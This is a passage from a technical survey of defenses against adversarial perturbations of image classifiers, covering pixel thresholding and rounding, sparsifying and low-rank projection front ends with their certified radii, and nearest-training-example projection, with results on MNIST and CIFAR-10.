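Suppose the projection step sets pixels below 1/2 to 0 and all others to 1. An attacker can flip only pixels within ε of 1/2, and flipping pixel i changes the score by |wᵢ|. Without thresholding, the attacker can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖₁. Thresholding therefore reduces the largest possible drop if the sum of |wᵢ| over pixels within ε of 1/2 is less than ε‖w‖₁.

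On data without gaps around the cut-offs, rounding gives no such advantage. Let s be the distance between neighbouring levels, and let the values be spread evenly within each rounding cell. If ε ≤ s, pushing a coordinate by ε in the harmful direction crosses a cut-off with probability ε/s. The rounded value then changes by the full step s, so its expected change is

(ε/s) × s = ε.

Summed over the coordinates, the expected worst-case drop in the score is ε‖w‖₁, the same as without rounding. A larger step s makes crossing a cut-off less likely but increases the drop from each crossing, and the two effects cancel. When ε > s, the attacker crosses ε/s cut-offs per coordinate on average, so the expected drop is still ε‖w‖₁.

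With many coordinates, the actual drop is usually close to this average. If the positions within the cells are independent, the drop has a standard deviation of √(ε(s − ε))·‖w‖₂ for ε ≤ s. For example, with 784 pixels, weights of 1/28, eight levels (s = 1/7) and ε = 8/255, the attacker can change about 22% of the rounded pixels. This lowers the score by about 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The drop without rounding is also 0.88.

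Rounding improves robustness when most values lie near the middle of their cells, but reduces it when they lie near the cut-offs. If every value were just beside a cut-off, a tiny perturbation could change each rounded coordinate by s.

### MNIST is nearly black and white

MNIST is well suited to thresholding because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 82% of the pixels are near 0 and 8% near 1. An attacker with ε below 0.5 cannot push a completely black or white pixel across a cut-off at 1/2, so only the grey pixels are exposed.

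Schmidt and colleagues tested whether the prediction of their Bernoulli model holds on these images. They replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with two fixed channels,

ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)),

where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the difference between the channels is 0 for pixels up to 0.1, rises steadily between 0.1 and 0.9, and is 0.8 for all brighter pixels. Later layers can therefore ignore small changes to black and white pixels, although changes to grey ones still get through.

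They trained networks with and without these channels on nested, class-balanced subsets of increasing size, then measured robust accuracy using an attack that took 20 small gradient steps within the epsilon-ball. The channels increased robust accuracy at a given training-set size, so the network needed significantly fewer examples to reach a given level. The channels also helped without adversarial training, and Schmidt and colleagues describe the resulting robustness at ε = 0.1 as "nearly state-of-the-art" for 2018. Their curves show the best test accuracy over several settings, so the absolute levels are somewhat optimistic. The channels made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

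The original network could have learned such channels by itself, and earlier adversarially trained MNIST networks did. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that thresholding explains many of the successful defenses on MNIST. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues likewise judged that the leading adversarially trained network did "not much better than simple input binarization".

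Eykholt and colleagues compared the two approaches under the same kind of attack, projected gradient descent. All four networks have the same architecture, apart from the added thresholding step.

| Network | Clean images | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.2% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary training with thresholding | 98.9% | 74.6% | 64.1% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 34.9% |
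| Both | 99.3% | 91% | 87.1% |

Adversarial training alone is more accurate at the perturbation size used in training but loses most of its accuracy at slightly larger sizes. With thresholding, accuracy declines more gradually because a larger ε exposes only a few more grey pixels. In a test with a weaker attack, training with thresholding took 2.9 minutes to reach 80% robust accuracy, compared with 96 minutes for adversarial training.

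#### Certified accuracy

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, computed a lower bound on robust accuracy. For each pixel, their method lists the rounded values an attacker can produce. It then runs the network on every combination of these values and certifies the image if the network classifies them all correctly.

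The method certified 96.4% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, compared with 94.2% for the best earlier certificate, which was much more complicated. The certified share fell to 69% at ε = 0.15, 25% at 0.2 and 4.3% at 0.3. However, accuracy at 0.3 was still about 97% under the strongest attack tried. The gap arises mainly because the method left images with more than 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations undecided, and 96% of the images exceeded this limit at ε = 0.3. For nearly all of these images, it is therefore unknown whether a harmful combination exists.

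#### Changes that thresholding hides

Thresholding can also remove differences that matter. A grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background is easy to see, but it disappears when the cut-off is 1/2. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) constructs pairs of images that people label differently but that become identical after thresholding. The classifier must give both images the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

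This shows a weakness in labelling every image in the ε-ball the same as its centre. In Goodfellow's comparison, real digits of different classes were far enough apart for this labelling to work, but artificial images with different meanings can be closer together. For large ε, a classifier can therefore lower its robust error by ignoring a real change of digit.

Results on MNIST are also weak evidence about other data. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) finds a robust network for a version of MNIST in which every pixel is exactly black or white. It also proves that when inputs are spread uniformly, a perfect decision boundary cannot be robust. Two data sets that look almost the same to people can thus differ in how hard they are to classify robustly.

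### Photographs and learned levels

Chen and colleagues tested rounding on five image collections, using attacks designed to account for the rounding step. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacks used a smooth approximation to find harmful directions and then checked the result with real rounding. The table shows results for networks trained normally on the original images. The first percentage in each cell is without additional rounding, and the second is with it.

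| Images | Levels | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.3 | 99.2% → 98.8% | 0% → 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2 | 0.1 | 91.2% → 77.2% | 0% → 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2/255 | 95.0% → 83.7% | 4.2% → 9.1% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 8/255 | 97.4% → 95.1% | 7.8% → 18.3% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 1/255 | 94.5% → 88.1% | 27.5% → 30.8% |

The gains are much smaller on photographs than on MNIST, as the calculation for evenly spread values suggests. The calculation does not predict the exact numbers because these networks are not linear.

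Retraining on rounded images can make a larger difference. A CIFAR-10 network retrained on two-level images had an accuracy of 80.4% on clean images and 46.4% under attack at ε = 2/255. An adversarially trained network without additional rounding had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.5% under attack at 8/255, a perturbation four times as large. Adding eight-level rounding to that network raised its accuracy under attack only to 46.8%.

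Evenly spaced levels can be a poor choice for some data sets. Chen and colleagues give the example of one-pixel images with values close to 0.6 in one class and close to 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1, while rounding to 0.6 or 1 keeps them apart. They therefore chose levels from the training data, either by repeatedly picking the most common pixel value and removing nearby values, or by minimising the total distance from the pixels to their nearest levels.

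They proved that the first method works in an idealised model where pixels form compact, widely separated clusters. If the learned levels are within ν of the true ones, rounding reduces perturbations of up to 5ν to errors of at most ν. But pixels in photographs don't form such clusters. With 300 learned colours, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still only 7.6% or 8.6% accurate under attack, depending on the method.

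An attacker can reach far more rounded images on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Chen and colleagues found that in the median MNIST image, the attacker could change about 47 of the 784 pixels after rounding, which allows 2⁴⁷ combinations. With 300 colours on CIFAR-10, the median number of combinations was about 300²⁷⁶. Large numbers like these make it infeasible to certify an image by checking every combination, but they do not prove that any combination fools the classifier.

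Researchers still use rounding as a defense or a baseline. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) rounds a program's features to 8, 6 or 4 bits, using fewer bits when the classifier is less certain. It claims to maintain performance against attacks adapted to the defense, but rounding is only one of the defense's two components, so the claim does not show how much rounding contributes. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses 3-bit rounding as one of three comparison methods for greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

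### How many thresholds, and where

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) varied the thresholds while keeping the rest of the classifier fixed. The classifiers it studied convert the input to bits and look up groups of bits in tables filled during training. They predict the class whose tables contain the most groups from the input. Each pixel supplies one bit per threshold, which is 1 if the pixel reaches that threshold. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a brightness of 0.7 becomes 1110.

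Coutinho and colleagues count the thresholds within ε of an input's coordinates. If there are none, no L-infinity perturbation of size ε can change any bit, so the prediction stays the same whatever classifier follows. For the version with exact tables, they also derive a certificate for inputs where some bits can change. Each group containing such a bit can lower the correct class's count by one and raise a competitor's by one, so the prediction is safe if the correct class leads by more than twice the number of these groups.

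On MNIST with ε = 0.15, an attacker can change at least one bit in 2.9% of the pixels with one threshold, 6.1% with two, 10.3% with four and 100% with six. The lowest of six evenly spaced thresholds is at 1/7, or about 0.143, so the attacker can push even a completely black pixel past it.

With one threshold, the exposed share is 2.9%, much smaller than ε = 0.15. If a linear classifier applied after thresholding had weights of equal magnitude, an attacker could lower its score by at most 0.029‖w‖₁, compared with 0.15‖w‖₁ without thresholding. The advantage would be smaller if the classifier gave larger weights to the grey pixels.

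More thresholds made the tested classifiers easier to attack but barely improved their accuracy on clean images, which stayed between 94.5% and 95%. A search that repeatedly moved single pixels just across a threshold, with a total L2 budget of 3, succeeded on 62% of the images with one threshold and 95% with six. The 62% success rate also shows that protection against L-infinity perturbations need not carry over to L2. An L-infinity attacker with ε = 0.15 cannot move a black pixel to the threshold at 0.5, but doing so adds only 0.25 to the squared L2 distance, so the L2 budget is enough for 36 such pixels.

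Coutinho and colleagues also tried L-infinity attacks computed on a substitute network. At ε = 0.15, when the most successful of four methods fooled the substitute, it also fooled the real classifier in 8.7% of cases with one threshold and 39.7% with six. The attacks did not use full knowledge of the real classifier, so its robust error could be much higher.

The position of the thresholds matters as much as their number. One classifier in the study places them according to each pixel's mean and standard deviation in the training data. For a pixel with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.05, all four thresholds lie between 0.75 and 0.85, and a change of 0.1 can flip all four bits. Random changes of ±0.1 reduced this classifier's accuracy on MNIST from 95.2% to 10.1%. With the same number of evenly spaced thresholds, accuracy was 94.2% on clean images and 94.3% with the same random changes.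 Putting thresholds where the data are densest preserves more detail but leaves many values close to a threshold.

The classifiers were less stable when sorting network traffic measurements into normal and malicious activity. Across three data sets and many threshold settings, random changes of up to 0.3 per feature lowered the accuracy of the version with exact tables by an average of 24 percentage points. Attacks of the same size computed on a substitute network lowered it by 36 points. Some of the altered measurements could not occur in real traffic, so these figures show how sensitive the classifier is rather than how well practical intrusions would work.

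## Projection onto sparse or low-dimensional representations

Rounding treats each pixel separately, so it ignores how neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Because they do, a few numbers can describe a picture well if they measure patterns instead of single pixels. A projection step can keep these numbers and discard the rest of the input, along with much of the attacker's perturbation.

### The sparsifying front end

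Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, analysed a step of this kind. It uses an orthonormal basis, which is a set of n mutually perpendicular vectors ψ₁, …, ψₙ of L2 length 1. Every input is a weighted sum of these vectors, and the weight of ψₖ, called its coefficient, is ψₖ·x. An input is K-sparse if at most K of its n coefficients are non-zero. The classifier works as follows:

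1. Compute all n coefficients of the input.
2. Keep the K coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
3. Add up the basis vectors, weighted by the remaining coefficients, to get a picture again.
4. Apply a linear classifier to this picture.

The procedure is non-linear because the coefficients that the second operation keeps depend on the input. The combined rule has different weights for each possible set of kept coefficients. If the operation always kept the same ones, the combined rule would be another linear classifier.

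For a picture of four pixels, the basis could be uniform brightness, (½, ½, ½, ½), and the three contrast patterns (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). The picture (1, 1, 0, 0) has coefficients 1, 1, 0 and 0, so a step with K = 2 leaves it unchanged. If an attacker adds (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1), only the last coefficient changes, from 0 to 0.2, and the step removes the perturbation completely. If the attacker instead brightens every pixel by 0.1, the first coefficient rises to 1.2, and the perturbation passes through unchanged.

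The projection step replaces an image with the nearest K-sparse image in the L2 norm. Because K-sparse images form a continuous set, the step removes only the part of a small perturbation that lies outside the chosen K directions.

### When the attacker cannot change the choice

Suppose x is exactly K-sparse. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size ε changes the coefficient ψₖ·x by at most ε‖ψₖ‖₁. Let M be the largest L1 norm of any basis vector and c the absolute value of the smallest kept coefficient. After the attack, every kept coefficient is still at least c − εM in absolute value, while a discarded one can rise from 0 to at most εM. The step therefore keeps the same K coefficients if

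c > 2εM.

A basis vector has L2 length 1, so its L1 norm is between 1 and √n, and is small for localised patterns. Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, have values of ±1/√s on a block of s pixels and zero elsewhere, so their L1 norm is √s, which is 4 for a block of 4 × 4 pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, represents a picture as a sum of waves that extend over all the pixels. For 28 × 28 pixels, a typical wave has an L1 norm of about 23, and the uniform-brightness pattern has one of 28. At ε = 0.1, the smallest kept coefficient must exceed 0.8 for wavelets that cover 4 × 4 blocks, but 5.6 for the DCT. Marzi and colleagues therefore expected wavelets to work better.

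Most wavelet bases also contain some coarse patterns that cover much of the picture, however, and these can make M as large as for the DCT. Comparing coefficients in pairs gives a sharper test. Let cᵢ be a kept coefficient, with the sign of ψᵢ chosen so that cᵢ is positive, and let cⱼ be a discarded one. The kept coefficient stays larger in absolute value under every perturbation of size ε exactly when

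cᵢ − cⱼ > ε‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖₁ and cᵢ + cⱼ > ε‖ψᵢ + ψⱼ‖₁.

This test also works if the discarded coefficients are not zero. In the four-pixel example, the simple condition guarantees a fixed choice only for ε below 0.25, while the pairwise test guarantees one up to 0.5.

### How much damage gets through

While the choice stays fixed, the step acts as an orthogonal projection onto the K kept basis vectors. Let w_S be the projection of the weight vector onto them:

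w_S = Σ (ψₖ·w) ψₖ, summed over the kept coefficients.

The perturbation then changes the score by w_S·δ instead of w·δ. A white-box attacker moves each pixel by ε according to the sign of w_S and changes the score by ε‖w_S‖₁. An exactly sparse input therefore has a certified radius equal to the smaller of c/(2M) and |w·x + b| / ‖w_S‖₁.

The damage without the step is ε‖w‖₁, so the step helps at a given input if ‖w_S‖₁ is smaller than ‖w‖₁. But an orthogonal projection can increase the damage. For example, subtracting the mean can nearly double it. The theorem in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* excludes such cases by assuming that the projection does not increase the ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm. An orthogonal projection cannot increase the L2 norm, so under this assumption it cannot increase the L1 norm either.

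Marzi and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over random classifiers. They assume that the n weights are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean and median zero. If μ is the average absolute weight, then without the projection step, an L-infinity perturbation of size ε can change the classifier's output by up to about εμn.

#### An attacker who does not know about the step

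An attacker who knows only w moves each pixel according to the sign of wᵢ. The damage without the step is ε times

‖w‖₁ = w·sign(w) = Σ (ψₖ·w)(ψₖ·sign(w)),

where the sum runs over all n basis vectors. Under the random-weight assumption, each of the n terms has mean μ. The step keeps K of them, so the expected sum falls from μn to μK. The standard deviation of the remaining sum grows only like √K, so for large K the damage is close to εμK with high probability. The step thus reduces it by a factor of K/n.

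#### A white-box attacker

An attacker who knows the step can do more damage, because the signs of w_S fit the remaining directions better than those of w. By the triangle inequality,

‖w_S‖₁ ≤ Σ |ψₖ·w| ‖ψₖ‖₁,

where the sum runs over the K kept vectors. The two sides are equal if these vectors do not overlap. Each ψₖ·w has the same standard deviation as a single weight, however large n is, so the growth of the bound depends on K and on the L1 norms of the basis vectors. Marzi and colleagues assume that these norms grow no faster than ln n and that the weights are bounded. With high probability, the damage is then at most K times a polylogarithmic factor, meaning a power of ln n. Compared with the classifier without the step, this is a reduction to K/n times such a factor. Their proof also assumes that the largest entry of each kept basis vector shrinks as n grows, but Hoeffding's inequality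 gives the same result without this assumption.

With 784 pixels and K = 16, K/n is about 2%. If the weights are normally distributed and the kept patterns are Haar wavelets on separate 4 × 4 blocks, the white-box damage is about 4K/n, or 8% of the damage without the projection step. If the kept patterns spread evenly over all the pixels, the fraction is about √(K/n), or 14%. Spread-out patterns can therefore still reduce the damage on average, but by a smaller factor.

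#### Trained weights are not random

The random-weight assumption is the weakest part of the analysis. A support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, so if every sparsified training image used the same K basis vectors, the weights would lie within their span. For new images with the same K basis vectors, w_S would equal w, and the projection would not reduce the perturbation's effect. Real images keep different coefficients, so they fall somewhere between this case and random weights. One can compute ‖w_S‖₁ for each image without the assumption, but the theorems do not give its value for a trained classifier.

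### Data that are only approximately sparse

Pictures are rarely exactly sparse. Most of the discarded coefficients are small but not zero, and this has two consequences. Discarding them changes the score even without an attack, by w·(x − P(x)). It also makes it easier to change the choice of coefficients. If the largest discarded coefficient has absolute value d, the condition c > 2εM becomes

c − d > 2εM.

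The condition therefore depends on the gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one, which can be tiny. For example, if the k-th largest coefficient is proportional to 1/k and K = 16, the gap is only 1/17 of the smallest kept coefficient. The ε at which the condition holds is then 17 times smaller than for exactly sparse data with the same c.

The step may even reduce robustness if the attacker can change which coefficients it keeps. Suppose each input has two pixels, the basis is the pixels themselves, and the step keeps only the larger one. A classifier with weights (1, −0.5) and b = 0 gives the input (1, 0.95) a score of 0.525, so its L-infinity radius without the step is 0.525/1.5 = 0.35. With the step, the classifier receives (1, 0) and the score rises to 1. But if the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second by slightly more than 0.025 each, the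 second becomes the larger one. The classifier then receives about (0, 0.975), which scores −0.49. The step therefore reduces the radius from 0.35 to 0.025, even though it raises the score of the original input.

Such a switch may not change the label. It replaces one pattern with another of almost the same strength, so the score hardly changes if the classifier's weights on both are small. The classifier may therefore withstand the attack even when the gap is too small for the guarantee to hold.

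A smaller K leaves the attacker fewer directions and usually makes the smallest kept coefficient larger, but it also removes more of the image.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

Marzi and colleagues tested the step on MNIST 3s and 7s. They trained a linear support vector machine on three quarters of the images, tested it on the rest, and retrained it on sparsified images for various values of K. Keeping 2% of the coefficients, about 16 of 784, worked best. In a longer paper, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, repeated the experiment with a different wavelet basis and pixel scale. The accuracies in the two experiments were:

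| | Pixels from −1 to 1, ε = 0.25 | Pixels from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No step, no attack | 98.20% | 98.64% |
| No step, attack | 0% | 0.25% |
| Step, no attack | 98.59% | – |
| Step, attacker unaware of it | 97.31% | 98.37% |
| Step, white-box attacker | 94.62% | 95.37% |

On the scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation in the earlier experiment is 0.125, so the two attacks are similar in strength. In that experiment, accuracy with the projection step fell by 1.3 percentage points against the unaware attacker and by 4 points against the white-box attacker. The best share of coefficients was between 1% and 5% for all pairs of digits.

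The white-box figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The attack calculates w_S from the original image and assumes that the perturbation won't change which coefficients are kept. When K or ε was large, the perturbation did change them, and the attack did less damage than the one that ignored the projection step. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore also tried an iterative version, which recalculates the kept coefficients for the perturbed image and adjusts the perturbation to match. This version did more damage in that range, but it still isn't guaranteed to find the most harmful perturbation.

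Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also measured how many of the kept coefficients stayed the same under attack. Most images approximately satisfied the condition for a fixed choice of coefficients. The share of unchanged coefficients had almost the same distribution for images classified correctly and incorrectly under attack, so changes in which coefficients are kept do not seem to explain most of the failures.

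The experiment does not show whether the input-dependent choice was needed. It used a standard support vector machine as its baseline and did not test a linear classifier trained for a large L-infinity margin or a fixed set of 16 wavelets. MNIST is also an easy test for any method that removes small changes, since thresholding works well on it.

#### Neural networks behind the same step

The same step helped a four-layer convolutional network classify all ten digits under attack, although the attacks were more successful against this network. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues kept 3.5% of the coefficients, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.31% to 98.97%. At ε = 0.2, the strongest attack, projected gradient descent with 100 random starting points, reduced accuracy to 5.12% without the step and 61.04% with it. Accuracy with the step was 85.35% under the fast gradient sign method, so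 testing with that attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness.

The attack was most successful when it kept recalculating the chosen coefficients to get gradients through the projection step. The network kept 64.62% accuracy when the attack treated the step as if it changed nothing, and 65.48% when the attack used the coefficients chosen before the recalculation. These differences are small, but the measured robustness does depend on how well the attack models the step.

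### Keeping only the signs of the coefficients

The sparsifying front end passes on every change to the coefficients it keeps. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) tried to prevent this by also rounding those coefficients. The method learns 500 patterns, called atoms, from clean CIFAR-10 images. Each atom covers a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in three colours, or 48 values, so there are about ten times as many atoms as dimensions. This overcomplete set is no longer an orthonormal basis, but it can describe a patch with fewer large coefficients.

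For each patch, the step keeps the 15 largest of the 500 coefficients. It then sets each of these to zero if its absolute value is below 3ε‖d‖₁, where d is the coefficient's atom, and otherwise replaces it with its sign times ‖d‖₁. A small network converts the result back to the shape of an image and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

A perturbation of size ε can change a coefficient by at most ε‖d‖₁. The threshold is three times this amount, so an attacker cannot turn a positive output into a negative one, which would require a change of at least 6ε‖d‖₁. The attacker can create or delete an output by pushing a coefficient across the threshold, but only if the coefficient starts between 2ε‖d‖₁ and 4ε‖d‖₁ in absolute value. Changing which coefficients are among the 15 largest can also create or delete outputs. These changes happen in jumps, as with pixel rounding, unlike changes to the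 kept coefficients in the sparsifying front end. Their effect depends on how many coefficients lie close to a cut-off.

On CIFAR-10, the method was more accurate than adversarial training on clean images and under L2 and L1 attacks, but less accurate under L-infinity attacks, for which the step was designed:

| | Clean images | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | L2, ε = 0.6 | L1, ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
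| Ordinary training | 92.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 43.27% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| Sparse coding front end | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

The adversarial training used only L-infinity perturbations, so the resulting network's low accuracy under L1 attacks fits the conflict between the two norms that Tramèr and Boneh found. Bakiskan and colleagues attribute their method's more even results to all three attacks having to act in the same way, by turning outputs on or off.

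None of these figures is certified, and the L-infinity result depended strongly on the effort put into the attack. Accuracy was 46.89% with 10 random starting points and 38.43% with 100. It fell to 37.33% when gradients could also pass through the 30 largest coefficients instead of the 15 largest. Using 1,000 small steps from a single starting point would have given a misleading 57.13%. A stronger attack could well lower the accuracy further.

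### Fixed projections and L2 certificates

If the projection is onto a fixed subspace, an attacker can't change which subspace is used. A linear classifier applied after the projection is still linear in the input, but the classifier can also be a neural network. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) used such projections to turn L2 certificates for neural networks into L-infinity certificates.

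#### The √n loss of randomized smoothing

Their L2 certificates come from randomized smoothing. This method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next most common has p_B, the smoothed classifier has a certified L2 radius of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

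where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, one estimates the probabilities from random samples, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Dividing an L2 radius by √n, where n is the number of coordinates, gives an L-infinity radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so an L2 radius of 1 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.018, or 4.6/255. Awasthi and colleagues cite three 2020 papers whose lower bounds show that randomized smoothing certificates cannot avoid this √n loss in the worst case.

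For a two-class linear classifier, one can check how much of the loss from dividing by √n reflects a smaller L-infinity radius. Smoothing does not change the classifier's decisions, and the formula gives its exact L2 radius. Dividing by √n gives the exact L-infinity radius if all weights have the same absolute value, but a certificate √n times too small if only one weight is non-zero, because the factor does not depend on which directions the classifier uses.

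#### The ∞→2 norm

A projection step limits these directions. Let Π be the matrix of an orthogonal projection. Its ∞→2 norm is

‖Π‖∞→2 = the largest value of ‖Πz‖₂ for ‖z‖∞ ≤ 1,

the greatest L2 length that an L-infinity perturbation of size 1 can have after projection. If the classifier f(Πx) has L2 radius r at x, its L-infinity radius is at least r / ‖Π‖∞→2.

To prove this, suppose an L-infinity perturbation z of size ε changes the label. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so x + z and x + Πz have the same projection and get the same label. The perturbation Πz therefore also changes the label, and its L2 length is at most ε‖Π‖∞→2. This length is at least r, so ε is at least r / ‖Π‖∞→2.

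The ∞→2 norm also equals the largest L1 norm of any vector of L2 length 1 in the subspace. For an r-dimensional subspace, it lies between √r and √n. The upper bound follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The lower bound holds because if each coordinate of z is +1 or −1, chosen independently at random, the average of ‖Πz‖₂² is r, so at least one choice gives a length of √r or more. Projecting onto r individual pixels gives exactly √r. If the subspace is the whole space, the norm is √n and the full loss returns.

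A low dimension is therefore not enough by itself. The earlier data, with one coordinate of 1 and 100 coordinates of 0.1, lie on a line. The vector v has L1 norm 11 and L2 norm √2, so the projection onto this line has an ∞→2 norm of 11/√2, or about 7.8, which is not far below √101, or about 10. Dividing the L2 radius of √2 by the projection's norm gives a certified L-infinity radius of 0.18, which in this example is also the true radius with the projection step in place. Dividing by √101 instead would give 0.14.

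Computing the ∞→2 norm exactly is NP-hard in general, but an upper bound is enough for a certificate. Let D be any diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries α₁, …, αₙ are positive and add up to n, and let h be the largest eigenvalue of D^(−1/2) Π D^(−1/2). Then ‖Π‖∞→2 is at most √(nh), because ‖Πz‖₂² is at most h(α₁z₁² + … + αₙzₙ²), which is at most hn when no zᵢ exceeds 1 in absolute value. Setting every αᵢ to 1 gives the bound √n. The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues repeatedly adjusts the αᵢ to lower the bound, and it can stop at any time because every intermediate value is a valid bound.

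#### Results, and the basis they apply to

Awasthi and colleagues looked for 200-dimensional subspaces of each 1,024-dimensional colour channel in CIFAR-10. For the three channels together, the norm was at most 30.22, compared with 55.42 without projection, so the same L2 certificate gives an L-infinity radius 1.8 times as large. The reconstruction error was at most 0.0345. Certified accuracy was higher over a range of radii than with ordinary smoothing.

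However, these certificates bound changes in DCT coefficients, not in pixels. Brightening every pixel of a colour channel by 0.01 changes a single DCT coefficient by 0.32, almost ten times the DCT radius of 0.033 that an L2 radius of 1 gives. The same approach would work less well in pixel coordinates, because any subspace that contains a uniform change of all pixels has an ∞→2 norm of √n, and a subspace of smooth, low-frequency patterns usually contains such a change or comes close to containing one.

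Awasthi and colleagues argue that perturbations should be small in the DCT basis to be invisible. They randomly changed a few DCT coefficients and found that people could see the changes even when the images stayed within 0.09 of the originals in pixel space. This supports studying DCT perturbations as well, but the result is still not a certificate for the usual epsilon-ball.

The certificate remains valid even if the data do not lie exactly in the subspace, because the proof makes no assumption about x. Accuracy falls, however, because the classifier never receives the part of the image outside the subspace. The projection can offset some of this loss because noise outside the subspace has no effect. For the same total noise, σ can therefore be larger by a factor of up to √(n/r), which is 2.3 for 200 of 1,024 dimensions. Certifying at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 1 reduced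 clean accuracy to about 50% with ordinary smoothing and about 65% with projection onto principal components. At very small radii, ordinary smoothing did better because it kept the whole image.

### Sparse principal components

Ordinary principal components usually involve all the pixels, while sparse principal component analysis looks for directions of high variance that each involve only a few. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares the two as a step before classification. If the rows of the matrix A contain the components and a linear classifier with weights u follows, the combined weights are Aᵀu. As with any linear step, the exact radius is the absolute value of the score divided by ‖Aᵀu‖₁. With several classes, it is the smallest of the radii between the predicted class and each competitor, each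 calculated using the difference of the two classes' weight vectors.

Steunou and colleagues conclude that sparser components reduce ‖Aᵀu‖₁ and so enlarge the radius. Their argument uses an upper bound that sums the L2 norms of the matrix columns, one for each pixel. But each component has L2 length 1, so if most of its entries are zero, the others must be larger. If the components still cover all the pixels evenly, the column norms need not shrink.

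A bound based on the rows of A better supports the conclusion. The L1 norm of Aᵀu is at most the sum over k of |uₖ| times the L1 norm of component k. A component with unit L2 norm can have an L1 norm of up to 28 if it uses all 784 pixels, but only about 6 if it uses 39 of them (5%). For the same u and the same score, sparse components therefore give a larger guaranteed radius.

Sparse components do not always help a linear classifier. For two pixels, the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) are sparser than (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, but both pairs span the whole plane, so they allow the same set of classifiers. The weights learned in training determine which pair gives the larger radius. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a given score, and report that the scores remained competitive in their experiments.

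The experiments used a network with two hidden layers after the projection, so the exact certificate does not apply to them. On MNIST, with 100 to 200 components, networks using sparse and ordinary components were almost equally accurate on clean images. About 5% of the weights in each sparse component were non-zero. Under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components but fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At ε = 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. The gap was wider under attacks that took many small steps.

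Results on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and frogs were similar, but accuracy was lower. Sparse components had only a slight advantage against an attack that used only the network's output probabilities. Keeping more components improved clean accuracy in both versions but slightly reduced robustness, as one would expect if the later components contain finer detail that an attacker can exploit. Sparse components were therefore more robust than ordinary principal components under the attacks tried. One could measure how much of this advantage is guaranteed, without running an attack, by putting a linear classifier after each projection and counting the test images with a certified radius above ε.

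## Replacing the input by its nearest training example

Sparse and low-dimensional projections keep part of the input, and with it part of the perturbation. A projection step can also replace the whole input with the nearest training example. If the linear classifier classifies every training example correctly, it then returns that example's label, so the combined rule is the one-nearest-neighbour rule.

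Under this rule, every linear classifier that labels the training set correctly makes the same decisions, whatever its weights or margin. A stored list of the training labels would give the same decisions, and it would also work for data that no hyperplane can separate. The robustness comes entirely from the projection step and depends on the distance used to find the closest example.

### A larger margin than any linear classifier

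Suppose the step measures L-infinity distance, and let Dᵢ be the distance from the training example x⁽ⁱ⁾ to the nearest example with the opposite label. Then Dᵢ/2 is a certified radius at x⁽ⁱ⁾. If an attacker moves x⁽ⁱ⁾ by less than Dᵢ/2, then by the triangle inequality the new input is still more than Dᵢ/2 away from every example with the opposite label, so the closest example is x⁽ⁱ⁾ or another one with the same label.

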